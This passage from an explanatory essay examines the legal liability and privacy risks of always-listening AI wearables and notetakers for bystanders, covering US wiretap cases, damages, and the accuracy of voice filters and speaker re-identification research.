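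Even without a recording, other people could obtain the text. A court could order Ana to produce her summaries, and Privacy Guides warns that seven days of them would reveal a lot to anyone who got malware onto her phone. A device that keeps months of transcripts would expose far more. Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* draws the same contrast with gadgets that record whole conversations.

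Deleting the audio also has a downside for the people summarized, because it destroys the best evidence of what they said. TechSpot notes that a summary's accuracy is harder to check without the audio. Suppose Carla's landlord threatened her, but Ana's summary reverses their roles. Carla has no recording to prove the error. Apple advises users to confirm important details with the people involved. Ana can do that with Carla, but not with the strangers, whom she doesn't know and who have no idea that a summary exists.

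### What deletion cannot supply

Deleting the recording does not give Carla a say. Fortuna argues that Apple's safeguards protect the wearer's data from misuse but leave the person across the table without any choice about being summarized. Plaud, which sells AI note-taking devices, tells its customers to get whatever consent the law requires. Fortuna found nothing comparable in Apple's privacy paper. Apple's support page does offer advice about manners, asking wearers to consider those around them when a conversation might be private or sensitive.

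Rules outside the law have the same gap. At Fleishman's gym, handwritten signs ban live streaming and ask members to be considerate when they record their workouts. A member who wears a watch with Siri Recap turned on breaks neither rule, although the watch may be summarizing what people say between sets. Whoever wrote the signs presumably wanted people to feel at ease, which depends at least as much on whether anyone is listening as on whether the sound is kept.

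Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, told CNN that interactions will change "if everybody's worried about somebody wearing a wire at all times". Someone with that worry would get little comfort from learning that the device deletes its audio, because they would object to the summary it keeps.

### The first official reviews

One state, New Hampshire, has confirmed that it is examining the watch. In *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch's Always Listening AI Features* (Cox, 2026), published on December 7, Michael Garrity of the New Hampshire Department of Justice says that the department's Data Privacy Unit is conducting a review and has been in touch with Apple. Garrity described the concern as technology that may "capture or retain audio" without people's knowledge or consent. Apple's promise addresses retention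 but not capture. Garrity did not name the law involved and declined to say more during the review. New Hampshire's wiretap statute is among the least favorable to a no-recording defense, but a review does not establish that anyone broke it.

The other states had done less, although the headline uses the plural. A spokesperson for the Illinois attorney general encouraged affected consumers to file a complaint and did not mention a review. The California attorney general's office did not respond. Ilana Beller of the consumer group Public Citizen said she had sent Cox's earlier article to state lawmakers and had brought up the watch at a meeting of about 80 legislators and staff from around the country.

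Cox also asked Apple whether the features are legal throughout the United States. Bot Mutiny's *New Hampshire DOJ Reviews Apple Watch Live Rewind and Siri Recap* (2026) reports that a spokesperson acknowledged the question but provided no statement. Apple tells users to follow the relevant laws, so for now Ana has to find out what those laws are.

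## Who is liable, the person wearing the device or the company behind it?

A bystander who sues over a captured conversation can name the wearer, the company or both. The wearer is the simpler defendant, because they turned the device on. The company's position depends mostly on whether its software is just a tool that the wearer uses, like a tape recorder, or the company is itself listening to the conversation. Judges in California have disagreed on this question.

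### Tape recorder or second listener

The dispute comes from section 631, the wiretapping section of California's Penal Code. It punishes anyone who taps a telephone line, reads or learns the contents of a communication in transit without everyone's consent, uses information obtained in those ways, or helps someone else do any of this.

A party to a conversation who listens to it does not violate section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA). In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man recorded his own telephone call and later played the tape to other people. A California appeals court held that section 631 did not apply, because neither party to a call is secretly listening to the other. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim that Papa John's had wiretapped visitors to its own website. Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that CIPA Only Applies to Third-Party Eavesdropping*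 explains that the trial judge had compared the company to a person taping a call.

A company that processes a call for one of the parties is harder to classify. It might be like the tape recorder in *Rogers*, or like Joan Clark in *Ribas*, who listened on an extension at the wife's request. Two rulings from the federal trial court in northern California set out the competing tests. Both concerned session replay software, which records what a visitor types and clicks on a website.

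In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the judge asked whether FullStory, Noom's software vendor, used the data for itself. FullStory captured Noom's data, stored it and let Noom analyze it, and nobody alleged that FullStory did anything else with it. The judge therefore treated FullStory as an extension of Noom, much like the recorder in *Rogers*.

In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge asked whether the vendor could use the data for some other purpose, even if it never did. The judge reasoned that section 631 already has a separate clause for using intercepted information, which would add almost nothing to the clause on listening if a vendor had to use the information before it counted as a third party. The judge also pointed out that the court in *Ribas* had not asked what Clark intended to do with what she heard. It was enough that she was a second listener whom the husband did not know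 about.

The capability test fits a bystander's complaint better, since Carla has no way of knowing what a company does with her words. But it could reach almost any online service. A company that stores voicemail could mine the messages, and it seems harsh to call it an eavesdropper for something it doesn't do. Judges have softened the test by looking for evidence in contracts and privacy policies, where a company has often reserved the right to use the data.

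Most of the AI cases have followed *Javier*. In *Ambriz v. Google, LLC*, Misael Ambriz sued Google over software that analyzed a call to Verizon's customer service line. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his first complaint but allowed him to amend it. In February 2025 the judge let the amended complaint proceed, rejecting Google's arguments that it merely supplied a tool and did not train its AI on the calls, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025). In November 2025 a federal judge in San Diego also chose the capability test in *Valencia v. Invoca*, a suit over software that turned customer calls into searchable transcripts and reports. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, note that the complaint also alleged actual use,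 so Invoca might have lost under either test.

All of these rulings came before anyone had to prove anything, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The evidence may not support them. Fisher Phillips' *Federal Appeals Court Hands Out Win in Website Chat Wiretap Case* describes a July 2025 Ninth Circuit decision in a customer's lawsuit over Converse's website chat. The court ruled for Converse because nothing in the evidence showed that the chat vendor had read her messages or tried to. So the ability to use somebody's words may be enough to start a lawsuit but not to win it.

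Section 631 was written for communications over wires, so for Ana's conversation in the café, Carla would rely on section 632, which covers confidential communications. Here too, a company that is only Ana's tool has not eavesdropped separately. But section 632 has no exemption for a participant who makes the recording, so treating the company as a tool leaves Ana as the only defendant.

On a video call the result could be almost the reverse. If Ana runs a notetaker and a judge decides that its maker is a third party, Ana may be liable under section 631's ban on helping with a violation, because she let the maker in. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* (2026) warns companies that they could be liable for a vendor's violations in this way.

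### Training on other people's speech

Judges give considerable weight to whether a vendor uses conversations to improve its AI. A vendor that trains on calls benefits from them itself, so it looks less like a tool the customer uses, such as a tape recorder.

The most detailed explanation is in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's to order a delivery and gave her name, address and credit card number to an automated voice that had thanked her for calling Domino's. She alleges that the voice belonged to ConverseNow, an AI company that Domino's had hired, and that nobody told her so. ConverseNow stated on its website that processing millions of conversations a month helped its system improve, and its privacy policy mentioned advertisements as well as products. The judge adopted the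 capability test and relied on these statements in letting the case proceed. Similarly, an earlier suit against Salesforce over chat software failed at first but survived once the plaintiff added details about how Salesforce trained its AI on the chats.

A federal judge in Illinois thought the same practice did not undermine the vendor's defense. Megan Lisota, the dental patient discussed earlier, had sued the telephone company RingCentral and Heartland Dental, which runs call centers for dental clinics. She alleged that RingCentral's AI transcribed and summarized her calls and scored her tone of voice. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois applied the federal Wiretap Act's exclusion for equipment that a communications provider uses in the ordinary course of its business.

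Judges disagree about how broad that exclusion is. Some ask whether the provider needs the interception to deliver its service, while others accept any legitimate business purpose. The judge in Lisota's case found that RingCentral passed even the stricter test, because it sold an AI telephone service and could not provide it without listening. She treated training on the calls as "incidental" to that service. Older cases against Google and Facebook had come out differently, but those companies had scanned messages to sell advertising. She dismissed the complaint without prejudice, so Lisota could file again.

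The reasoning is a little uncomfortable, since a company could qualify for the exclusion by advertising its listening as the product. It is also unlikely to help the makers of pendants and watches. Lisota accepted that RingCentral, which carried her calls, was a communications provider, but a pendant or watch doesn't carry the strangers' conversation it records. A notetaker like Granola has a similar difficulty, because Zoom or Microsoft provides the call and Granola only listens to it.

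### The suits against notetakers and voice agents

Otter.ai was the first large AI notetaker to face this question in court. Its Notetaker joins Google Meet, Zoom and Microsoft Teams meetings and transcribes them live, according to the first complaint, *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), which a judge later combined with three other suits. The plaintiffs, who attended meetings but had no Otter accounts, allege that Otter recorded them without everyone's consent and trained its AI on what they said. Otter answered that it only provides a service for the account holder or the host of the meeting.

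In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee in San Jose refused to dismiss the main claims against Otter in the leading case for bystanders. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) reports that the allegations about training let the plaintiffs argue that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) lists the surviving claims as those under the federal Wiretap Act, the California act and Illinois's law on biometric data, such as voiceprints. Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims but let the plaintiffs amend them. Several plaintiffs also failed to show a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026), and many people recorded in a café would fail for the same reason.

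The suit against Granola concerns software that other people on a call can't see. Tarra Chamberlain, a Florida resident, filed it on July 30, 2026, on behalf of a nationwide class and a smaller California one, according to PPC Land's *Granola sued for recording meetings without consent to train AI models*. She never used Granola, but she alleges that someone else in her online meetings did, and that it transcribed what she said without her knowledge. The complaint quotes Granola's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." In *The Wave Continues to Build*, Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026) call a class of people who never used the product a novel theory.

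Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) describes how Granola handles notice and training. Users can turn on a chat message or a video watermark that tells others about the notetaker, but both are off by default. Training on anonymized data is on by default for free and business plans. Users who opt out get no guarantee about data Granola has already used, and Chamberlain cannot opt out without an account. Granola says it does not save audio, but that defense is no stronger here than it was for Apple.

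The law firm thought Chamberlain's federal claim was the weak one. The Granola user agreed to the capture, and one party's consent is enough unless the exception for criminal or tortious purposes applies. Without the federal claim, she would be a Florida resident relying on California statutes, and a nationwide class would be hard to maintain. The firm also expected that a loss for Otter, which at least appears in the participant list, would be a very bad sign for Granola. Otter lost within days, though only at the pleading stage. As of August, Granola had not yet answered the complaint.

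*Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, filed in a California state court in July 2026, concerns an AI agent that answers phone calls. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, explain that the plaintiff called a Chipotle and heard that the call would be recorded. She alleges that SoundHound's agent then took her order, transcribed the call and kept her name and card details to improve SoundHound's AI. She also alleges that the recording notice did not tell her another company was involved. Her claims include one under section 632.7, which covers cell phone and cordless calls.

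That claim may already be in trouble. Daily Journal's *Federal judge limits California call-recording law to traditional phones* (2026) describes a June ruling that section 632.7 does not apply when one side of the call uses an internet phone system, which a service like SoundHound's probably does. But a California state court doesn't have to follow the ruling, and the plaintiff's other claims do not depend on it. She also made no federal claim, which makes it harder for SoundHound to move the case to federal court. Bleicher and Landis think she did this because state courts can be easier on plaintiffs who have trouble showing harm.

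The cases closest to the situation at Ana's table involve face-to-face conversations. Patients in two California suits, *Saucedo v. Sharp Healthcare* and *Stewart v. Kurien*, allege that ambient AI tools recorded their medical visits without consent. They also allege that the tools' notes falsely documented patient consent, which would have made the recordings lawful.

### Showing that something happened

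A plaintiff in federal court also needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused. Two Google users sued the company for turning on its Gemini AI by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, alleging that Gemini could read their private communications. In July 2026 Judge Noel Wise dismissed the suit, *Thele v. Google*, because the users "have not alleged that their own data has been impacted", as quoted in Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). She gave them 21 days to amend their complaint, and they did. The class-action lawyer Vivian Wen takes the ruling to mean that plaintiffs must allege what an AI tool actually did, not just what it could do.

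Under *Javier*, a company can be a third party because of what it could do with a person's words, but that person cannot sue in federal court over possibilities alone. The Otter plaintiffs alleged that Otter had actually recorded and kept their conversations, and Judge Lee accepted that as an injury.

Carla would find this harder than Otter's plaintiffs did. She can say that Ana wore a device, but she can't see the transcript or prove that one exists, and a court would normally order Ana to hand over her records only after the complaint had survived a motion to dismiss. The strangers would not know whom to sue. A device that gives bystanders no notice is therefore harder for them to challenge, even though the lack of notice would be their main objection.

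### Devices that start listening by mistake

Some of the largest payments so far have come from lawsuits over voice assistants that turned on by mistake. In 2019, news outlets reported that contractors for Apple and Google were reviewing recordings that Siri and Google Assistant had made after mishearing a wake word. Users sued both companies. Apple agreed to pay $95 million, and owners could claim up to $20 per device. Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million. Both denied wrongdoing, so neither settlement decides who is liable for an accidental recording.

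When a device starts recording by itself, the company is the more natural defendant. Ana did not intend to intercept anything, which gives her a nearly complete defense. The company might also deny intent, but it hears about such mistakes from all its customers. A plaintiff could argue that a company acts intentionally if it knows its device often wakes by accident and keeps the recordings anyway.

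The Apple settlement paid owners of Siri devices, so a dinner guest whose remarks set off somebody else's phone could not claim money. Google's settlement also covered some people who had not bought a device but whose speech Assistant had captured by mistake, which is closer to what a bystander needs.

In 2026 the litigation moved to Meta's smart glasses. One wearer alleges that his glasses recorded several conversations although he never said the trigger words, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*. More than 70 users have sued over intimate or sensitive footage that they say reached paid reviewers abroad, according to MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026). These plaintiffs bought the glasses, so they are in Ana's position, not Carla's.

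Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* describes an amended suit by dozens of consumers alleging that Meta secretly stores private videos from the glasses to train its AI. The suit now includes claims on behalf of bystanders who neither bought the glasses nor agreed to be recorded. If a judge approves the bystander class, Meta could not argue that its members had accepted its terms. Identifying those members will be difficult, because Meta can list its customers, but listing everyone who has walked past a pair of glasses would require facial recognition, a worse intrusion than the one alleged in the suit.

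Whoever is held liable may also have trouble getting an insurer to pay. Sellers (2026), in *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land*, describes a complaint that combines wiretap claims with the theory that the glasses are a defective product, as insurers narrow their cover for data gathering and generative AI. Meta can afford an uninsured loss, but one might bankrupt a startup selling pendants.

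### When the maker does the intercepting

Outside California, the best guide to a maker's liability is a federal case about spyware, *Luis v. Zang* (2016). Joseph Zang installed a monitoring program called WebWatcher on a computer that his wife used, and it captured the messages she exchanged with Javier Luis. Luis sued the program's maker, Awareness Technologies, which said that it only sold the software and that Zang had done any intercepting.

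The Sixth Circuit let the claim proceed over one judge's dissent. Luis had alleged that WebWatcher copied messages as people sent them and immediately routed them to the company's servers, where the customer could log in and read them. If so, the company itself had acquired their contents. The court also allowed a claim based on the federal ban on making and selling covert listening devices, because the company had allegedly stayed involved in operating the program after selling it.

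A company that sells a tape recorder has no role in what the customer later records. Many ambient agents are closer to WebWatcher, because the speech or its transcript goes to the maker's servers and the maker's software summarizes it. By this reasoning, Apple would be in a better legal position if Siri Recap did all its work on the phone instead of sending Apple's servers a condensed version of what people said.

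Two differences help the makers of memory aids. First, neither Luis nor Zang's wife, who were exchanging the messages, had agreed to the monitoring. Ana agrees to the capture of her own conversations, and under federal law her consent also covers the company that processes them. Second, Zang bought WebWatcher to spy on someone, while a company selling a memory aid can say that it never meant to listen to strangers.

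That second argument is weaker for a company than for Ana. She might pick up the strangers' talk once, without noticing. A company with a hundred thousand devices in cafés and offices can be certain that they pick up strangers every day, even if it doesn't know which ones. Under the Second Circuit's reading of "intentionally", certainty alone may not be enough, because the company still has to want the result. A plaintiff would probably do better with evidence of a design choice, for instance that the company could have filtered out distant voices but chose to keep them to make the transcripts more useful.

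### What the terms of service do

Makers' terms usually make the customer responsible for consent. Granola says that its customers "remain responsible for determining what notice or consent is required". *Who Really Controls Your Digital Likeness in the Age of AI Wearables?* (Riveros Gomez and Spector, 2026) found that Bee asks its users not to record people without permission and that Limitless, which makes a recording pendant, requires consent from everyone involved. Limitless also offers a guide to asking for consent. When a user ignores these terms, the companies generally tell the bystander to contact whoever made the recording.

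Carla can at least follow that advice, because she knows Ana. The strangers would have to contact someone they don't know, about a recording they have never heard of.

A contract between Ana and a company cannot give Carla's consent or take away her right to sue, but it does help the company blame Ana. The company can say that it designed the product for people who ask first, and that Ana broke the rules. The contract may also require Ana to cover the company's costs if a bystander sues. Saladrigas and colleagues advise businesses to look for such clauses before they buy, but Ana probably didn't read her contract.

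A company's terms can also be used against it. Plaintiffs quote privacy policies to show that a vendor reserved the right to use conversations, as Taylor did against ConverseNow and the Chipotle customer did against SoundHound. A company that tells customers to get everyone's consent can hardly claim not to know that consent matters, especially if it advertises that nobody will notice the product.

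Companies still win on consent when the plaintiff was a user. Lia (2026) observes in *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* that judges still accept arguments based on privacy policies early in a case. That defense doesn't work against people who never saw the policy, which is one reason suits by non-users worry the industry.

Riveros Gomez and Spector note that Limitless promises commercially reasonable efforts to delete information about children under 13, and ask why it doesn't do the same for adults who never consented. The comparison is fair up to a point, but to delete a bystander's words on request, a company has to work out which words are theirs, which may require recognizing their voice.

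### What the café could cost

Under section 2520 of the U.S. Code, a successful plaintiff can recover actual losses plus any profit the violator made. The court may instead award $100 for each day of violation or $10,000, whichever is greater, if that exceeds the losses and profit combined. California's section 637.2 provides $5,000 per violation or three times the actual loss. Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) notes that a plaintiff can get the $5,000 without proving any loss.

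The table shows the most each bystander could claim from Ana in fixed damages for one morning, counting one violation per person. It leaves out Dev, who took no part in the conversation.

| Bystander | Federal | California | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | $0 | $5,000 | Ana's own consent is enough under federal law; in California, the crowded table |
| Barista | $10,000 | $5,000 | Ana's consent covers her own order; chat with other customers at a busy counter is hardly private |
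| Each stranger | $10,000 | $5,000 | Ana did not mean to hear them; loud talk has no protection |
| All four | $30,000 | $20,000 | |

Ana would almost certainly never pay the full $50,000. A court might refuse to award both sums for the same injury. Under the federal statute, a court "may" award damages, and several appeals courts have taken this to mean that a judge can award nothing. All four claims probably fail if the café is busy, nobody is whispering, and Ana is only trying to remember her own conversation.

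These claims become stronger if the facts change slightly. Suppose Carla and Ana speak quietly about Dev and stop when the barista comes over. Carla then has a reasonable claim for $5,000 in California. If Ana also moves her device closer to the strangers because they are whispering about something interesting, each stranger has a good federal claim for $10,000 and a California claim. The barista's claim doesn't improve much in either case. Even if Ana came in every morning and deliberately recorded the counter, damages at the daily rate would exceed the $10,000 minimum only after 100 days.

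The strangers might prefer a state court, because a federal court could find that they lack standing. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), the Ninth Circuit found that a shopper had no standing to sue over software that recorded her movements on a pet supply website. Since then, Lia reports, federal courts in such cases have looked for disclosure of "highly offensive" information. A summary of a stranger's chemotherapy might meet that standard, but one of holiday plans probably wouldn't. The judge in *Lisota*, however, asked only whether the harm resembled the old tort of intrusion, and she thought that secret listening plainly did.

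Few lawyers would take a case against Ana for $5,000. But 10,000 Californians with the same claim against a company would together be seeking $50 million. So the suits target the makers, even though the law often gives bystanders a more straightforward claim against the wearer.

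## Can a device recognize voices well enough, and lawfully, to leave people out?

Software that knew Ana's voice could keep her words and drop everyone else's, so she would not have to ask strangers for permission. Current systems do this well with long sentences in quiet places, but much less well in a café. Leaving out one particular person also raises a legal problem, because the device needs a voiceprint to recognize that person, and Illinois requires written permission to make one.

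### How software compares two voices

Speaker verification starts with enrollment. Ana speaks for about 20 seconds, and a neural network converts the recording into her voiceprint, a list of numbers called a vector (192 numbers in a common design called ECAPA-TDNN). Engineers train the network on recordings of thousands of people until it produces similar vectors for clips of the same person and dissimilar vectors for clips of different people.

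When the microphone picks up new speech, the network turns that into a vector too. The software compares it with Ana's by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the threshold is 0.5, the software counts a clip that scores 0.6 as Ana and a clip that scores 0.4 as someone else. A lower threshold lets in more of the strangers' speech, and a higher one loses more of Ana's.

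| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| False positive rate | Bystanders' clips accepted as Ana ÷ all bystanders' clips |
| False negative rate | Ana's clips rejected ÷ all of Ana's clips |
| Equal error rate | The value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal |
| Diarization error rate | (Missed speech + false alarms + speech given to the wrong speaker) ÷ all speech, in seconds |

Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%. Researchers use the equal error rate to compare systems, but a maker doesn't have to run its product at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. The false positive rate is what matters to the strangers, and a maker can lower it by discarding more of Ana's speech. The diarization error rate, used for software that labels every speaker, can exceed 100% because the software can report speech where there is none.

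### Accuracy outside good recordings

On a standard test made from online videos of celebrities, one recent system has an equal error rate of 0.14%. In *OpenSVBench*, Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026) tested 18 publicly available systems under more varied conditions, using 9.15 million pairs of clips. The best system had an average equal error rate of 10% across 11 kinds of condition.

Short replies are especially difficult. In *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents*, Gautam (2026) tested several systems on customer telephone calls, where an AI agent has to tell the caller from a television or a relative in the background. The last row of the table gives Gautam's best result on live calls, and the other rows come from Shangguan and colleagues. Where a row has two figures, each is the average over the 18 systems for one of two collections of recordings.

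| Condition | Equal error rate | In the café |
|---|---|---|
| Half-second clips | 31% and 36% | The barista's "thank you" |
| Three-second clips | 5% and 16% | A full sentence |
| Distant microphone | Roughly 15% to 18% | The strangers' table |
| Slight overlap between speakers | 5% and 15% | Ben agreeing while Carla talks |
| Heavy overlap | 18% and 30% | Three friends talking at once |
| Live calls, clips of up to about a second | 31% | Short replies |

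The effect of background noise is less predictable. Two systems of the same family were trained on different recordings, and on the same noisy, echoing test one had an equal error rate of 6.5% and the other 23.5%. Gautam found that cleaning up the sound first usually made recognition worse. One noise remover raised the error of all four competitive systems by two to five percentage points, probably because it smoothed away the fine detail that distinguishes voices.

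Even the strongest systems in *OpenSVBench* had equal error rates of 20% to 22% on accents and dialects, so a filter that works for most wearers may work badly for others.

These figures come from single clips, and a real device could combine several clips from the same speaker. But the café has most of the conditions in the table at once, and the tests mostly covered them one at a time.

### Separating everyone at the table

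Diarization has the harder task of sorting out all the voices without knowing any beforehand. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading systems on 196.6 hours of speech in five languages. The best had a diarization error rate of 11.2%, and the best open-source one 13.3%. Missed speech caused most of the errors, followed by confusion between speakers.

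Diarization errors rise quickly as recording conditions get worse. In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) tested software on 129 office meetings, each recorded through a single room microphone. The best diarization component had an error rate of 18%. Adding background noise and chatter raised it to 30%, and on recordings of home dinner parties it reached 68%. A system for police body cameras, described in *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026), had an error rate of 44.7%, of which 23 points were missed speech, 14 were false alarms and only about 8 were speech attributed to the wrong person. Conditions at Ana's table are probably closer to those at the dinner parties than to those in the office meetings.

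A memory product also has to recognize the same speaker from one day to the next. Vispute and colleagues tested systems that started with no voiceprints and created one, from up to 30 seconds of speech, whenever a voice matched none already stored. The meetings had twelve participants, but the systems ended up with 14 to 75 identities on the clean recordings, and the worst had 124 on the noisy ones, about ten per real person. The researchers' own company built the system with the lowest counts, 14 on the clean recordings and 21 on the noisy ones, though a competitor also had 14 on the clean ones.

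A company could therefore delete a bystander's voiceprint on request and still hold several others of the same person under different labels. Overlapping speech can spoil voiceprints too. In a test on 20 meetings, the share of words that were wrong or attached to the wrong person rose from 41% to 68% when the software used mixed voices to tell speakers apart.

### CONCORD: an assistant that keeps only its owner's words

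The most developed proposal for leaving bystanders out is a research system called CONCORD. *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (Srivastava, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an always-listening assistant that keeps only its owner's speech and gets the rest of the conversation from other people's assistants.

The filter runs on a phone, where an ECAPA-TDNN network checks overlapping two-second windows of sound against the owner's voice. It takes about 0.08 seconds to process each second of audio. The researchers aimed for a 1% false positive rate and accepted that the phone would lose some of the owner's words.

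The researchers tested the filter on 232 YouTube videos with several speakers, which contained 2,612 minutes of audio and 8,268 speaker turns and gave about 104,400 windows. They report a false positive rate of 0.8%, a false negative rate of about 12% and a true positive rate of 99.2%. These cannot all describe one setting, because the true positive rate is the share of the owner's windows that the filter accepts, and a filter that misses about 12% of them accepts about 88%. The 99.2% may be the true negative rate, the share of other people's windows that the filter rejects, since that rate would be 99.2% if the false positive rate is 0.8%. The 0.8% and the 12% fit the researchers' description of a cautious threshold, so they are the figures to use.

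Even these figures are probably optimistic for a café. The researchers used a network trained on celebrity videos and tested it on other online videos, the kind of material such systems handle best. Gautam found that an ECAPA-TDNN system performed about as well as its rivals on prepared telephone recordings, with an equal error rate of 30%, but reached 51% on live calls, which is no better than chance. Gautam's clips were shorter than CONCORD's windows and came through telephone equipment, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it suggests that nobody should rely on the 0.8% figure before testing the filter where people would use it.

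Suppose the filter works. Carla says, "Could you send me the lease by Friday?" and Ana answers, "Sure, I'll send it then." CONCORD stores only Ana's sentence, which mentions neither the lease nor the day. It then tries to fill in these missing details in stages.

First, a language model tries to work out what "it" and "then" refer to from Ana's earlier sentences, her location, the time and her calendar. Next, it checks the result against a list of required details, such as a specific event or time for a plan, or a name, dose and frequency for a medical item. If any details are still missing, Ana's assistant sends a short question to Carla's assistant.

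To decide whether to answer, Carla's assistant weighs how close the two people are against how sensitive the information is. It judges closeness from how they talk, for example whether they use first names or titles.

| Relationship | Low sensitivity | Medium sensitivity | High sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Share | Share | Share |
| Social | Share | Ask the owner first | Stay silent |
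| Professional | Ask the owner first | Stay silent | Stay silent |

The phone buzzes privately to ask the owner. A separate rule blocks items such as bank credentials and government ID numbers for anyone who is not an intimate. If Carla was deliberately vague ("I had some personal stuff"), the assistant treats the subject as more sensitive.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this part on dialogues from a set of about 5,700 written by a language model. CONCORD found 91.4% of the gaps, compared with 46.2% for a language model without its rules. CONCORD also classified the relationship correctly 96% of the time, withheld information in 97% of the cases where it should have, and shared it in 86% of the cases where sharing was appropriate.

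This gives Carla more control than any other design described so far, because what she said reaches Ana's records only through Carla's own assistant. But she has to have such an assistant, and the barista probably wouldn't have one that communicates with customers' phones. The researchers have tested only two-person conversations and list group talk as future work, so their results don't cover even three friends around a table. In California, recording only one side of a conversation may still count as recording the conversation, as *Gruber v. Yelp* showed.

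CONCORD, like any voice filter, does not protect Dev when other people talk about Dev. If Ana says, "So Dev has started chemotherapy?", the rule for medical items could treat the missing drug and dose as a gap and prompt Ana's assistant to ask Ben's assistant for them. If Ben's assistant had classed Ana and Ben as intimates, the table would let it answer.

### What a 1% error rate lets through

A false positive rate of 1% sounds small, but the amount of stored speech depends on how much bystanders say. Suppose Ana's device picks up two hours of other people's speech a day and divides it into two-second windows, laid end to end:

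- 2 hours = 7,200 seconds = 3,600 windows
- 1% of 3,600 = 36 windows
- 36 windows × 2 seconds = 72 seconds

The device would keep 72 seconds of bystanders' speech each day, or more than seven hours a year. Two seconds is long enough to say "Dev has started chemotherapy." The daily total would be 12 minutes at a false positive rate of 10% and 36 minutes at 30%.

How much of Ana's record is hers depends on how much she talks. If she speaks for half an hour, she produces 900 windows. The device loses 12% of them and keeps 792, along with the 36 from bystanders, which make up about 4% of the record. If she spends the day working quietly in a café and speaks for one minute, the device keeps about 26 of her windows and the same 36 from bystanders, so more than half of what it files under her name would be other people talking. Joseph Cox's watch, which had no voice filter, also did worst when its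 wearer was silent.

A maker could reduce the errors by requiring several matches in a row, but a stranger who sounds like Ana in one window will probably sound like her in the next. Two consecutive false matches would therefore happen more often than the once in 10,000 pairs expected if errors were random. Even if the average error rate were low, the device would often record a few people, perhaps including Ana's sister.

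### Recognizing people from their words

Most products delete only the audio and keep everyone's words. Software can still use vocabulary, sentence length and small habits of speech to tell whether two transcripts come from the same person.

In *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution*, Aggazzotti, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether programs can tell speakers apart using only transcripts of telephone conversations between strangers. They used 1,944 pairs of transcripts. In about half, one person talked about two different topics, and in the rest, two people talked about the same topic, so a program that relied on subject matter would go wrong. Each program's score was the chance that it ranked a same-speaker pair above a different-speaker pair, so guessing would score 0.5. The best program, originally trained on written text, scored 0.71 on transcripts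 typed by people and between 0.67 and 0.74 on automatic transcripts.

Bad transcription gave speakers little protection. When the researchers ran a German speech recognizer on the English calls, it got about 90% of the words wrong, but the programs still did nearly as well, perhaps because a person's pronunciation causes the same mistakes each time. The programs could also use how long people spoke at a stretch, though the researchers warn that this may be a quirk of their data.

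Longer samples of more uniform talk give better results. In *Authorship Verification of Transcribed German-Language Videos*, Halvani and Titze (2026) collected 300 videos from 150 people who talked about home repairs, mathematics or personal finance. They replaced names with placeholders and masked topic words, leaving mainly grammar and connecting words. On the home repair videos, the best method correctly judged whether two transcripts came from the same speaker in 53 of 60 pairs (88%). It recognized 24 of the 30 same-speaker pairs and wrongly matched one of the 30 others. The test is small, and people explaining things to a camera may speak more consistently than friends at a café.

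These methods don't need a large neural network. The two strongest in the German test counted or modeled short sequences of characters and words. For *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts*, Aggazzotti and Smith (2025) built StyloSpeaker, a program that compares stylistic features. According to Halvani and Titze, filler words, laughter and brief responses such as "uh-huh" contributed most to its decisions. An agent that stores a word-for-word transcript keeps these features.

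Some researchers propose disguising the voices in recordings, but people can sometimes still be identified. In *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization*, Garg, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2026) changed the voices in telephone recordings and tried to match each person with undisguised speech from another call. With 15 utterances from each side, a program that used only the sound had an equal error rate of 39%, and one that used only an automatic transcript had a rate of 27%. With five utterances the transcript gave 38%, so the risk grows as the agent collects more speech. The attack worked much better when the researchers trained the program on disguised speech and disguised both sides of the comparison, with an equal error rate of 7% from the sound alone.

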